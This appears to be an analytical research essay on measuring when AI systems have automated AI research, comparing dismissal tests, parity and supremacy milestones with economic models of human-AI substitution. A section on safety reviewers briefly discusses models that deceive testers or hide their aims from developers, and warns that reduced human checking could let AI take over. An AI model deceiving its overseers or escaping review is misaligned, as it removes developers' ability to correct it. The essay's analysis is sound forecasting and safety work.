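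The average covers tasks with very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. People who were good at the task seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI.

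If this pattern holds in AI research, the staff's contribution could become negative around the time the AI overtakes them, rather than shrinking gradually towards zero. But most of these experiments involved short decisions, such as classifying an image, and only about a tenth of the results came from tasks where people created something. Combinations of people and AI did noticeably better in those creative tasks than in the decision tasks. Research involves both kinds of work, and its projects last for months.

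The AI systems in the review are also old. The somewhat newer trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual reference materials. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could consult it gained very little, perhaps because they treated it like a search engine or stuck with their first impressions. Training might have helped, so the result doesn't show that doctors had nothing to add.

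Evidence from AI research itself is thinner. If Greenblatt is right that a few minutes of human tips a day would help AI agents a lot, people's contribution is still well above zero. Chan and colleagues propose a proper comparison of AI systems alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same AI research tasks. They warn that the result would depend on how skilled the people are and which tasks the organisers choose. It would also depend on the rules for working together. A win for the mixed team would show that human review helps if people only reviewed the AI's work, but not if people and AI divided the tasks and worked separately.

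### When people slow the work down

Even a careful human reviewer can make an AI's decisions worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer corrects 10 decisions in every 100 and wrongly reverses 4, which raises the share of correct decisions from 80% to 86%. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 2.5 and wrongly reverses 4.75, so the share falls from 95% to just under 93%.

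In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *r* the share of correct decisions the reviewer reverses, the reviewer helps only when

*c × e > r × (1 − e).*

With the numbers above, the reviewer becomes a hindrance when the AI's error rate falls below about 9%. The reviewer hasn't changed, but there are fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions to spoil.

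People also cause delay. If each experiment takes eight hours and its results then wait four hours for somebody to approve the next step, a chain of experiments moves at two thirds of the speed it could. To make up for the wait, human approval would have to make each experiment 50% more valuable. The company can avoid some of this loss by running unrelated experiments in the meantime to keep its chips busy, but not when every experiment depends on the previous result.

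If removing the whole staff would speed research up, the company has gone past zero contribution to a stage that Cotra calls supremacy. A company can also meet the zero-contribution test because its researchers' gains and losses cancel out. Suppose 20 of its 40 researchers make progress 6% faster and the other 20 make it 6% slower. Together they add about nothing, but the company shouldn't treat them all alike, because keeping only the first 20 would make progress about 6% faster.

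Economists faced this problem when they tried to count surplus workers. Basu, in *A Theory of Surplus Labour*, studies a market where labourers are too poor to eat enough to work well. When some of them leave, wages rise, the others eat better, and total output can increase. The number of surplus workers could then mean either the largest number who can leave before output falls below its original level, or the number whose departure would maximize output.

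The definitions differ for a research company in which too many people give instructions to the AI systems. Its rate of progress is 100 with all 40 researchers present.

| Researchers present | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 40 | 100 |
| 30 | 104 |
| 25 | 105 |
| 20 | 104 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 60 |

By the first definition, 30 of the 40 researchers are surplus, because the company is as fast with 10 as with 40. By the second, only 15 are, because progress is fastest with 25. Basu prefers the second definition because it remains consistent as people leave. After 10 of the 15 have gone, 5 are still surplus. Under the first definition, 20 people should still be surplus after 10 of the 30 leave, but the company's speed has now risen to 104, and it can spare only another 10 without falling below that speed.

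### What a measure of speed leaves out

Some of the staff may have no effect on the rate of progress, *V*, and still do necessary work.

Safety reviewers are the clearest case. Chan and colleagues say that people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand it and can exercise informed control over it, for example by checking the AI's work for errors. They track oversight separately from the pace of progress and note that oversight can reduce productivity. Someone who holds up a training run for two days to check whether the model has learned to deceive its testers will count as a small loss in *V*.

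Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking everything the AI systems produce becomes a bottleneck on progress, but that if people stop checking, the systems gain the power to take over. A company could therefore get closer to zero human contribution by reviewing less, even if its AI did not improve.

A second case is people who decide what the AI is for, who might want the next model to be good at medicine and poor at manipulating people. Two companies could improve at the same rate on the same benchmarks and end up with very different products.

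A company may also need a human to answer for the results. If a regulator requires a named person to sign a safety report, the signature adds nothing to the model's abilities, but the company may not be able to release the model without it. An AI system might write a better report, but it can't be fined or sent to prison if the report is false.

One can reply that safety reviewers do affect speed over a long enough period, because uncaught errors slow later research. Suppose review slows a company by 5% every quarter, but without it an unnoticed serious fault ruins all the work in one quarter out of ten. If the reviewers catch every such fault, the company averages 95% of its full speed with them and 90% without them, so they make it faster in the long run. If they catch only half, its average speed is about the same with or without them.

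The reply is strong, but a short trial would usually miss the benefit. In about 66% of year-long trials, no serious fault would occur and the company would appear better off without its reviewers. Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct method of sorting the AI's past work by how closely people reviewed it, then counting the defects found later. This would show how many faults the reviewers prevent, but not how much each fault would have set back progress.

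Reviewers may also become less useful if they only review. Chan and colleagues point out that people who no longer do research can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A company could start with reviewers who prevent one quarter in ten from being ruined and find a few years later that they approve everything.

The reply also covers only errors that damage the research. A model that helps a customer make a weapon may write training code just as well as one that refuses. The same may be true of a model that hides its real aims from its developers, at least until it acts on them. The reviewers who prevent such things might not speed up progress over any period, but a company that met the zero-contribution test would still have good reason to employ them.

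## Why the two tests can disagree

If only speed counts, both tests depend on what share of its speed a company would lose if all its researchers left. When measurement is good, a loss too small to measure is also smaller than the slowdown the dismissal test tolerates, so any company that meets the zero-contribution test also passes the dismissal test. When measurement is poor, a company can meet the zero-contribution test but fail the dismissal test. For example, a ten-quarter trial can miss a staff contribution of 8%, which is above Greenblatt's limit of 5%.

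A bigger problem is that a company mostly sees single departures, which can be a poor guide to this number.

### What single departures reveal

Suppose that people never slow progress, so that an extra researcher either raises the speed or leaves it unchanged. Suppose also that the company would be exactly as fast with nobody as with its full staff of *h*. Then

*V(0, a) ≤ V(1, a) ≤ V(2, a) ≤ … ≤ V(h, a) = V(0, a).*

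The sequence never falls, and it ends where it began, so all its terms are equal. Every researcher's marginal product is therefore zero at every staff size. This conclusion doesn't follow without the assumption that people never slow progress, because some researchers could speed progress up while others slow it down by the same amount.

The converse is false, as it was at the invented company in year 1. A similar company might have 100 researchers and AI systems that do everything except decide which experiments get the chips. Any ten researchers can make all the decisions in time. With nine, a tenth of the decisions go unmade and progress slows by a tenth, and so on until progress stops at zero researchers. Neither the hundredth researcher nor the fiftieth adds anything, but the company can't dismiss all 100.

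The group contribution is the sum of the marginal products at every step from the full staff down to nobody:

*V(h, a) − V(0, a) = [V(h, a) − V(h − 1, a)] + … + [V(1, a) − V(0, a)].*

At the company of 100, ninety of these terms are zero and the other ten are each worth a tenth of the company's speed. If people left one by one, the first ninety departures would have no effect and the ninety-first would slow the company by 10%. The same thing can happen with two people. If two researchers can repair the training code and no AI system can, losing either one has no effect, but losing both does.

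Each departure often causes at least as large a loss as the one before. In that case, the group's contribution is at least the loss from the first departure multiplied by the number of staff. The true figure may be close to that minimum or far above it, depending on how human and AI labour combine.

### People and AI as interchangeable labour

The simplest assumption is that an hour of AI work can replace an hour of human work on anything, so that only the total matters. Let *h* be the labour of the staff and *a* the labour of the AI systems, both counted in researchers, and let

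*V = (h + a)^0.3.*

The exponent represents diminishing returns to labour when the supply of chips is fixed. Doubling total labour raises the speed by only 23%. If people supply 10% of the labour and all leave, the speed falls by about 3%, to 0.9^0.3, or 96.9% of what it was.

| Share of labour from people | Slowdown if they all leave |
|---|---|
| 62% | 25% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 16% | 5% |
| 10% | 3% |
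| 1% | 0.3% |

A company could therefore come very close to passing Cotra's test while people still did more than 60% of the research labour. That share depends heavily on the exponent. If speed were proportional to labour, people could do no more than a quarter of it.

In this model, the effect of losing one researcher is a good guide to the effect of losing them all. If 100 researchers supply the 10%, losing any one of them reduces the speed by about 0.03%, which suggests a total of 3.0% for the group. Losing all 100 reduces it by 3.1%.

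Humans could come to supply a tiny share of a company's research labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how many researchers one developer's AI systems could replace if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power to run as today's models. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the time a person would work in a day. That implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the paper allows for an error of about tenfold in either direction. At the low end, a company with 2,000 human researchers and AI systems doing the work of 2 million more would slow its research by 0.03% if it dismissed the people.

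In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives something close to interchangeability for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that computing power keeps growing. Eventually AI does all the *bottleneck* work, which is work that has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. From then on, the contributions of people and compute add together instead of multiplying each other, and a person's labour counts as the amount of compute needed to replace it. People still contribute by freeing compute for other uses, but their share of output approaches zero as computing power grows.

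If AI research went the same way, the staff's contribution would keep shrinking but never quite reach zero. The company would pass Cotra's test first, then Greenblatt's, and would meet the zero-contribution test only once the staff's contribution was too small to measure.

### Essential inputs and weak links

An input is *essential* if output is zero without it, however much there is of everything else. When labour is interchangeable, people are not an essential input. Whether an input is essential depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, and companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, then σ is 2. In the standard models, both inputs are essential if σ is 1 or less, and a company can do without either one if σ is above 1.

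Different kinds of average show the effect. Take two inputs and let output be their average.

| Kind of average | σ | Both inputs at 1 | One rises to a million | One falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | infinite | 1 | about 500,000 | 0.5 |
| Geometric | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harmonic | 0.5 | 1 | almost 2 | 0 |

With the harmonic mean, making one input a million times larger doesn't quite double output, but removing the other input reduces output to zero. AI progress is like enlarging one input (the fourth column), and dismissing the staff is like removing the other (the fifth column).

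Economists call tasks that combine in this way *weak links*. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models people and machines as perfect substitutes within any one task, but with σ between tasks below 1. Even with unlimited output from every other task, total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

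Benjamin Jones (2025) makes a similar observation about economics, his own field, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In a minute, his computer can invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced anywhere near that much faster since computers took over the job. He also cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In the median field, they combined roughly as a harmonic mean. The study compared teams of people, so it is only indirect evidence about people and AI.

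Benjamin Jones calculates how much AI could speed up research under harmonic averaging, assuming machines initially account for a third of research spending. Infinitely productive AI that took over a quarter of people's current tasks would make research at most four times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times. Research would still stop if the people doing the remaining 10% were dismissed.

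### When some tasks need people

Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI companies. Its central equation is

*R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ*

- *R* is research output. For software of a given efficiency, the rate of improvement is proportional to *R*, so *R* can stand in for *V*.
- *L* is human labour.
- *f* is the automated share, the fraction of research tasks that AI systems can do.
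- *C* is the supply of computing power.
- *α* (alpha) sets how much extra labour helps when compute is fixed.
- *ζ* (zeta) sets how much extra compute helps directly.

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and doing more of any other task can't make up for leaving one of these undone. If AI can do half the tasks, people have twice as much time for each of the rest, which is why the equation divides *L* by *1 − f*. At *f* = 0.99, they have 100 times as much. The AI systems do their tasks so quickly that they never delay the work.

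With *α* = 0.3, multiplying the labour on each remaining task by 100 multiplies research output by 100^0.3, or about 4. METR's assumptions imply an *α* of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.1, the same increase in labour would multiply output by only 1.6.

Each person's marginal product is *αR/L*. Automation raises *R* without changing *α* or *L*, so at *f* = 0.99 an extra researcher also adds about four times as much output as before. But if the company dismisses everyone, *L* is zero, and so *R* is zero for any *f* below 1. The table sets research output without automation to 1.

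| Automated share | Research output | Loss if one of 100 researchers leaves | Output if all leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 99.9% | 7.9 | 0.3% | 0 |

Removing one of a company's hundred researchers slows it by 0.3%, no matter how much AI has automated. A company that recorded each researcher's contribution as a percentage would therefore see no change while AI went from doing none of the tasks to doing 99.9% of them. Adding up those percentages would also mislead the company, because they total 30% while the researchers together contribute 100%.

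People can even look interchangeable with AI systems while being essential. Tadepalli's model also reserves some tasks for people, but lets them help with the other tasks when there isn't enough AI labour to go round. Research output then equals the sum of human and AI labour. Suppose AI systems can do 95% of the tasks and supply the labour of 90 researchers, and the company employs ten people. Let σ between tasks be 0.5, at the low end of the 0.5 to 0.67 that Tadepalli found in comparable models. His formula gives these results:

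| People | Research output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 9 | 99 |
| 5 | 95 |
| 2 | 89 |
| 1 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 |

At first, the staff spend half their time on tasks that AI could also do. When people leave, the others drop those tasks and concentrate on the 5% that AI can't do, so each of the first five departures causes a loss of only one point. The last departure causes a loss of 80 points, assuming that the last person can do every task that AI can't. Extrapolating from the first five departures would therefore underestimate the loss from dismissing all ten people, putting it at 10%, well within Cotra's limit.

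### When chips are the limit

A shortage of chips can make both people and AI look dispensable. Let the speed of research be the harmonic mean of labour and experiment compute, in units chosen so that one researcher needs one unit of compute. A company has fifty researchers, AI systems that can do the work of another fifty, and a single unit of compute. Its speed is

*2 ÷ (1/100 + 1/1) = 1.98.*

If all the people leave, labour falls from 100 to 50 and the speed drops to 1.96, a loss of 1%. The company easily passes the dismissal test, and only an enormous trial could detect what its staff had contributed. But keeping the people and switching off the AI would also reduce the speed by 1%, because the company has so few chips that either half of the workforce can keep them busy.

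If the same company had 100 units of compute, losing either half of its labour would slow it by a third. It would then fail Cotra's test, even though its staff and AI were the same.

So even if the whole staff of a company with very few chips add nothing, this shows only that its AI can use those chips about as well as people can. Finding that a single researcher adds nothing is even weaker evidence. If the company had no AI and 100 human researchers shared the one unit of compute, losing one of them would slow it by about 0.01%.

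It is uncertain how often chips are the limit in practice. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates σ between research compute and labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that companies could replace chips with more thinking. But larger models need larger experiments. When the paper instead counts how many experiments near the size of the best models a company can afford, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

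The estimates are based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The paper also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, and notes that its second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio has changed.

Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest how companies could get better evidence. The most reliable method is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, but this is expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, idle staff probably indicate a shortage of compute.

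Some evidence suggests that better thinking helps even when experiments are limited. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort and in a fourth setting where it had to keep thinking between experiments. The model's research gains rose with the amount of text it generated. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) instead gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex faster chips for eight research topics. The resulting papers scored no better, averaging 4.26 compared with 4.51 on the slower chips, and the study concludes that the agent was limited by its weak experiment design.

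These were small projects, and agents at a large company may compete much harder for chips. But if good judgment still improves results when chips are scarce, staff with better judgment than the AI would make a visible difference even then. A trial in which the whole staff made no difference would therefore be stronger evidence about the AI's research taste than the harmonic-mean example suggests, because in that example all labour is equally good.

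### Could AI do the last tasks badly, or avoid them?

Dismissal stops research in METR's model because *f* approaches 1 without reaching it. Kwa describes this and the rule that no task can make up for another as deliberately conservative assumptions. In the AI Futures Project's model, the measure of coding automation levels off at 105% by default, so sufficiently capable AI systems can do all the coding. Kwa finds that figure somewhat arbitrary. Tadepalli's model keeps some tasks for people at every level of technology, and he says this makes it unsuited to analysing full automation. Neither his model nor METR's is evidence that a company would stop without its staff, because both assume that it would.

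The assumption is hard to check by looking at who does what today. In Benjamin Jones's model, a research team gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person. So people may be doing tasks that AI could also do, but at a higher cost. If the company dismissed those people, it would have to use AI for their tasks despite the higher cost.

Suppose a round of research takes 20 hours. Experiments take ten of those hours, and 20 researchers spend the other ten deciding what to do next, working in turn for half an hour each. If AI systems need 15 hours to make equally good decisions, a round without people takes 25 hours, so progress slows by 20% and the company passes Cotra's test. If they need 20 hours, a round takes 30 hours, so progress slows by a third and the company fails. Research stops only if the AI systems never reach a usable decision.

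Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for almost any shortcoming in AI's work. In research, this might mean trying more ideas. If half of the experiments people choose succeed but only a fifth of those AI chooses do, the AI needs two and a half times as many experiments for each success. With the same chips, it would make 40% as many discoveries. The company would clearly fail the dismissal test but would still make progress.

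Tadepalli doubts that quantity can replace quality so easily. He finds it implausible that, as the standard model of research implies, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Whether quantity can replace quality probably depends on how easily the company can check the results. A company can time a thousand mediocre attempts to speed up a program and keep the fastest, but it can't afford to try a thousand plans for its next large training run.

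AI systems might also avoid a task altogether. Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as permanent but allow new procedures for doing them. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. AI systems could similarly replace a researcher's judgment about an idea with a batch of small experiments, though this would use some chips.

Or they could give up on the improvements that need people and work on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues show why this might work only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, the total only halves. A company that had dismissed its staff could make good progress towards this limit and then stall, which a short trial wouldn't reveal.

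Past automation suggests that few tasks will always require people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business would have lost about 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. The estimate is rough, partly because they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines had taken over and when. It also covers seven decades, so it is weak evidence about whether AI could take over a particular research task in the three months that a dismissal test might allow.

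If a company's AI could do 99% of its research tasks, dismissing the staff would therefore probably slow research sharply rather than stop it. The size of the slowdown would depend on how well the AI did the remaining 1%, which the 99% figure does not measure.

### How each case fares

The table shows the results of both tests for the examples above, using Cotra's limit of 25% for the dismissal test and the whole staff's contribution for the zero-contribution test. In every case, the loss from a single departure is about 1% or less, which is too small to detect.

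| Case | Loss if one person leaves | Loss if all leave | Dismissal test | Zero-contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, any ten of whom are enough | 0 | 100% | Fails | Fails |
| Interchangeable labour, with 100 researchers supplying 10% | 0.03% | 3% | Passes | Passes unless the trial is very long |
| METR's model, with 100 researchers and 99% of tasks automated | 0.3% | 100% | Fails | Fails |
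| Tadepalli's model, with ten researchers and 95% of tasks automated | 1% | 100% | Fails | Fails |
| Scarce chips, with 50 researchers supplying half of the labour | 0.01% | 1% | Passes | Passes unless the trial is very long |
| AI needs 15 hours for decisions that take 20 researchers ten | 1% | 20% | Passes | Fails |

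## Criteria in between: tolerated slowdowns, comparison with removing the AI, and a small remaining staff

Forecasters have placed milestones at several points between a company depending completely on its researchers and not depending on them at all. Some milestones compare the company's full speed, *V(h, a)*, with its speed after dismissing all its staff, *V(0, a)*. Others use a third quantity, *V(h, 0)*, the rate of progress if the staff stay but stop using AI for their work. In that case the company would still have AI models to improve, but no AI system would do any of the research.

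### From adequacy to supremacy

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones that could apply to any industry. *Adequacy* comes when machines can first produce anything at all without people. Farming hasn't reached it. Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, but tractors and harvesters would do nothing without people, so removing the people would reduce yields by 100%. *Parity* comes when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people increases output.

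| Criterion | Condition | If all researchers leave, progress |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *V(0, a) > 0* | continues at some speed |
| Dismissal at 25% (Cotra) | *V(0, a) > 0.75 × V(h, a)* | slows by less than a quarter |
| Dismissal at 5% (Greenblatt) | *V(0, a) ≥ 0.95 × V(h, a)* | slows by 5% at most |
| Dismissal at 0% | *V(0, a) ≥ V(h, a)* | does not slow |
| Supremacy | *V(0, a) > V(h, a)* | speeds up |
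| Parity | *V(0, a) > V(h, 0)* | slows less than it would without the AI |

Apart from parity, the criteria are listed from easiest to hardest, and a company that meets one of them also meets those listed before it. A company that meets parity also meets adequacy. One that meets supremacy also meets parity, unless the AI makes the staff slower. Beyond these two implications, parity can be easier or harder to meet than a given dismissal test, depending on the company.

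If measurement were perfect, a company whose staff contribute nothing would meet both the 0% dismissal test and the zero-contribution test. In practice, Greenblatt's 5% test is close to the zero-contribution test, because such a small contribution is hard to detect.

Defining *V(0, a)* as the speed after the inherited plans have run out is especially important for adequacy. Without this definition, almost any company with working AI agents would count as adequate.

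Cotra illustrates supremacy with chess, where anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers without human partners. Measuring performance per dollar makes supremacy easier to reach, because the money saved on salaries can buy more chips. Suppose a company's staff make research 3% faster, and their salaries equal 10% of its spending on chips. With a fixed supply of chips, dismissing them slows research by about 3%. But if the company spends the salaries on 10% more chips, and research speed grows with the square root of computing power, research ends up almost 2% faster than before. The condition in the table leaves out this saving.

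### What a tolerated slowdown allows

The model of interchangeable labour shows how much human work is compatible with each limit. If people supply a share *s* of the labour and all of them leave, the speed falls to *(1 − s)^α* of what it was, where *α* describes how much extra labour helps. Setting this equal to *1 − t*, where *t* is the tolerated slowdown, gives

*s = 1 − (1 − t)^(1/α).*

The earlier shares of 62% and 16% were for an *α* of 0.3. Other values give very different results.

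| *α* | Human share at a 25% limit | At a 5% limit | At a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 1% |

A company with 100 researchers and an *α* of 0.3 meets the 25% limit once its AI systems do the work of about 62 more researchers. They must do the work of about 540 to meet a 5% limit, and about 2,900 to meet a 1% limit. Greenblatt's 5% limit requires almost nine times as much AI labour as Cotra's 25% limit.

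If *α* is 0.1, the bottom of the range that METR's assumptions imply, AI systems that do the work of only six researchers could replace a staff of 100 with a slowdown of just under 25%. The company would have so few chips for its size that six human researchers without AI could also have kept it at three quarters of its speed. Passing at 25% shows that the company can do without its staff, but it may be weak evidence of how much of the research AI does.

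A forecaster who wants "automated" to mean that people supply no more than a tenth of the labour could set the limit at a slowdown of about 3% for an *α* of 0.3, or about 1% for an *α* of 0.1. A company would find it very hard to measure slowdowns that small.

### Is 25% beyond parity?

Cotra writes that she meant her 25% threshold to describe AI systems "somewhat better than parity". Two hypothetical companies show that AI systems can meet the threshold without fitting that description.

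| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with people and AI | 100 | 100 |
| Speed with AI alone | 20 | 80 |
| Speed with people alone | 10 | 90 |
| Slowdown without the people | 80% | 20% |
| Slowdown without the AI | 90% | 10% |

Company A has reached parity, because losing its AI would slow it down more than losing its staff. It would still lose 80% of its speed if it dismissed its staff, so it fails Cotra's test by a wide margin. Company B passes Cotra's test with a 20% slowdown but hasn't reached parity, since it would rather give up its AI than its staff.

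At company A the two slowdowns add up to 170%, because people and AI make each other much more productive. At company B they add up to only 30%, because each can do most of the other's work.

How these criteria compare depends on how much AI speeds up the staff. If the staff work *u* times as fast with AI as without it, then *V(h, 0)* is *V(h, a) ÷ u*, and a company at parity can lose up to *1 − 1/u* of its speed by dismissing them.

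| Speed-up from AI, *u* | Largest slowdown compatible with parity |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% |
| 1.33 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

Cotra's test is therefore stricter than parity if AI makes the staff more than a third faster, and Greenblatt's 5% limit is stricter if AI makes them more than about 5% faster. On the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt calls parity a bit weaker than full automation, which is true of nearly any company whose staff find AI useful.

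Cotra's claim is less secure. With interchangeable labour, a company of 100 researchers reaches parity when its AI does the work of 100 more. With an *α* of 0.3, it passes Cotra's test much sooner, when its AI does the work of 62 more and has made the staff only about 16% faster. In this model, parity is harder to reach than Cotra's test for any *α* below about 0.42, which includes the whole range that METR's assumptions imply.

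But Cotra expects that at parity people will still be better at many important subtasks, so the company would be more like A than B. Greenblatt's experience in early 2026 supports her. He found that AI systems had poor taste and judgment in many domains, and that these were improving substantially more slowly than the systems' general ability to work as agents. A later update from the AI Futures Project, though, cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If AI catches up with people in every area, companies may become more like B, especially where chips are scarce. For now, Cotra's order seems more likely to be right, but a forecast for one milestone still can't be used as a forecast for the other.

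A company can come to depend more on its people without losing parity. Suppose its people alone would progress at a speed of 10 and its AI alone at 12. If they work together badly, at a combined speed of 15, dismissing the people would slow progress by 20%. If better tools raise the combined speed to 60, the same dismissal would slow progress by 80%. The company is at parity in both cases, because parity doesn't depend on how well people and AI work together.

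### What it means to remove the AI

The *V(h, 0)* in Cotra's definition is hard to specify for an AI company. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI now generates and filters training data and supplies the reward signal that models learn from in post-training. Removing the AI might include ending these uses, which would leave people to grade millions of answers by hand, or it might mean removing only the agents that write code and run experiments. The broader removal makes *V(h, 0)* much smaller, so weaker AI is enough for the company to reach parity.

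Greenblatt's version replaces the ban with a date. A company has reached parity when it would be better off firing all the people who work on AI research than going back to AI from 2020:

*V(0, a) > V(h, a₂₀₂₀).*

This is slightly harder to satisfy than Cotra's condition if AI from 2020 would give the staff any help. It is also easier to imagine, because many researchers remember working with those tools. The staff would keep today's chips and everything they have learned since 2020, so the speed of research in 2020 isn't the right comparison. Some of today's training methods would stop working, because they rely on newer models to produce or grade the data.

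### The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher

The AI Futures Project's headline description of its Automated Coder, as AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, sounds like a dismissal test for coders. But the more exact definition in a footnote is a form of parity. An Automated Coder, if dropped into the present day with its budget of 5% of the company's compute, would be as productive on its own as the human coders would be with no AI. Writing *C* for the speed of coding and *c* for the number of human coders, the condition is

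*C(0, a) = C(c, 0),*

whereas replacing the coders without loss would require *C(0, a) = C(c, a)*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has wording closer to the footnote. The milestone arrives when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The gap between *C(c, 0)* and *C(c, a)* could be very large. In its later update, the AI Futures Project estimates how much faster AI will make a company's coders by the time the milestone arrives. Its simple extrapolation uses a factor of 20, and its full model gives 32 in the median case. By these figures, a company that had only just reached the milestone would lose 95% to 97% of its coding speed if it dismissed its coders.

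For example, suppose a program takes people 100 hours to write without AI. AI can do 95 hours of that work almost instantly, but it takes 100 hours to do the remaining five because it keeps getting the program's purpose wrong. AI alone therefore takes as long as people alone, so it qualifies as an Automated Coder. Together they need only five hours, because people do the part that AI does badly. Dismissing the coders would make each program take 20 times as long.

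If AI couldn't do the last five hours' work at all, people and AI together would still finish in five hours and the speed-up would still be 20, but AI alone would never finish. In a comment under the update, a reader makes a similar objection, and a good one, asking why a large speed-up, without evidence that the AI works independently of a company's programmers, should imply that the company could fire them. The AI Futures Project's full model links the two through an assumption about how the automated share of coding rises with AI's capabilities, and the project assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Measuring the speed-up doesn't test that assumption.

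The loss to AI research as a whole would be smaller than 95%, because coding is only part of the work and much of the rest is waiting for experiments. A company that had dismissed its coders could also give its AI more than 5% of the compute, which would recover some of the speed but leave less for experiments. On the other hand, an Automated Coder doesn't have to be able to choose an experiment. Its arrival wouldn't even show that AI is adequate for AI research, because people would still be setting the direction.

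The Superhuman AI Researcher has a more demanding comparison. Its headline description is that it makes all human researchers obsolete. It must qualify as an Automated Coder, and under the footnote its research taste must also be as good as that of a company with only human researchers, each as skilled as the best one. According to estimates in the later update, an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher, so AI that only matched the company's typical researcher would fall well short.

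This brings the Superhuman AI Researcher closer to its headline than the Automated Coder is to its own. If AI chooses experiments as well as the best person at the company, most of the staff can't improve on its choices. A few still might, because copies of one AI system are likely to share its blind spots, and a person with equally good judgment but different blind spots could catch some of its mistakes. The definition also leaves a gap in coding, because the AI has to match only coders who work without AI. That gap may not matter much if AI coders have improved far beyond the minimum by then.

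Raising the standard for the human team is another way to close such gaps. The AI Futures Project's earlier milestone, the Superhuman Coder, had to match a company with 30 copies of each coder, all as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. Ordinary coders could add very little to an AI that did 900 times the work of a team of top coders, unless they were vastly better at some essential task.

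Kwa regards the model in METR's research note as a forecast of when an Automated Coder or Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, though the model doesn't separate coding from research taste. The model's own milestone, 99% automation, is weaker than either definition. With an *α* of 0.3, removing the AI at that point would reduce a company's speed by 75%, while removing the people would still reduce it to zero. Under the model's assumptions, the company would have reached neither parity nor adequacy.

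### How few people are enough?

A company might keep a few researchers and let AI systems do everything else. For a limit of 5%, the question is how small *n* can be while

*V(n, a) ≥ 0.95 × V(h, a).*

If *n* can be zero, the company passes Greenblatt's version of the dismissal test. The table gives the answer for several companies from earlier examples, using an *α* of 0.3 where the model needs one.

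| Company | Staff | Slowdown if all leave | People needed for 95% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company, year 1 | 40 | 90% | 4 at most |
| Invented company, year 3 | 40 | 20% | 30 |
| Any ten researchers are enough | 100 | 100% | 10 |
| Interchangeable labour, half of it from AI | 100 | 19% | 69 |
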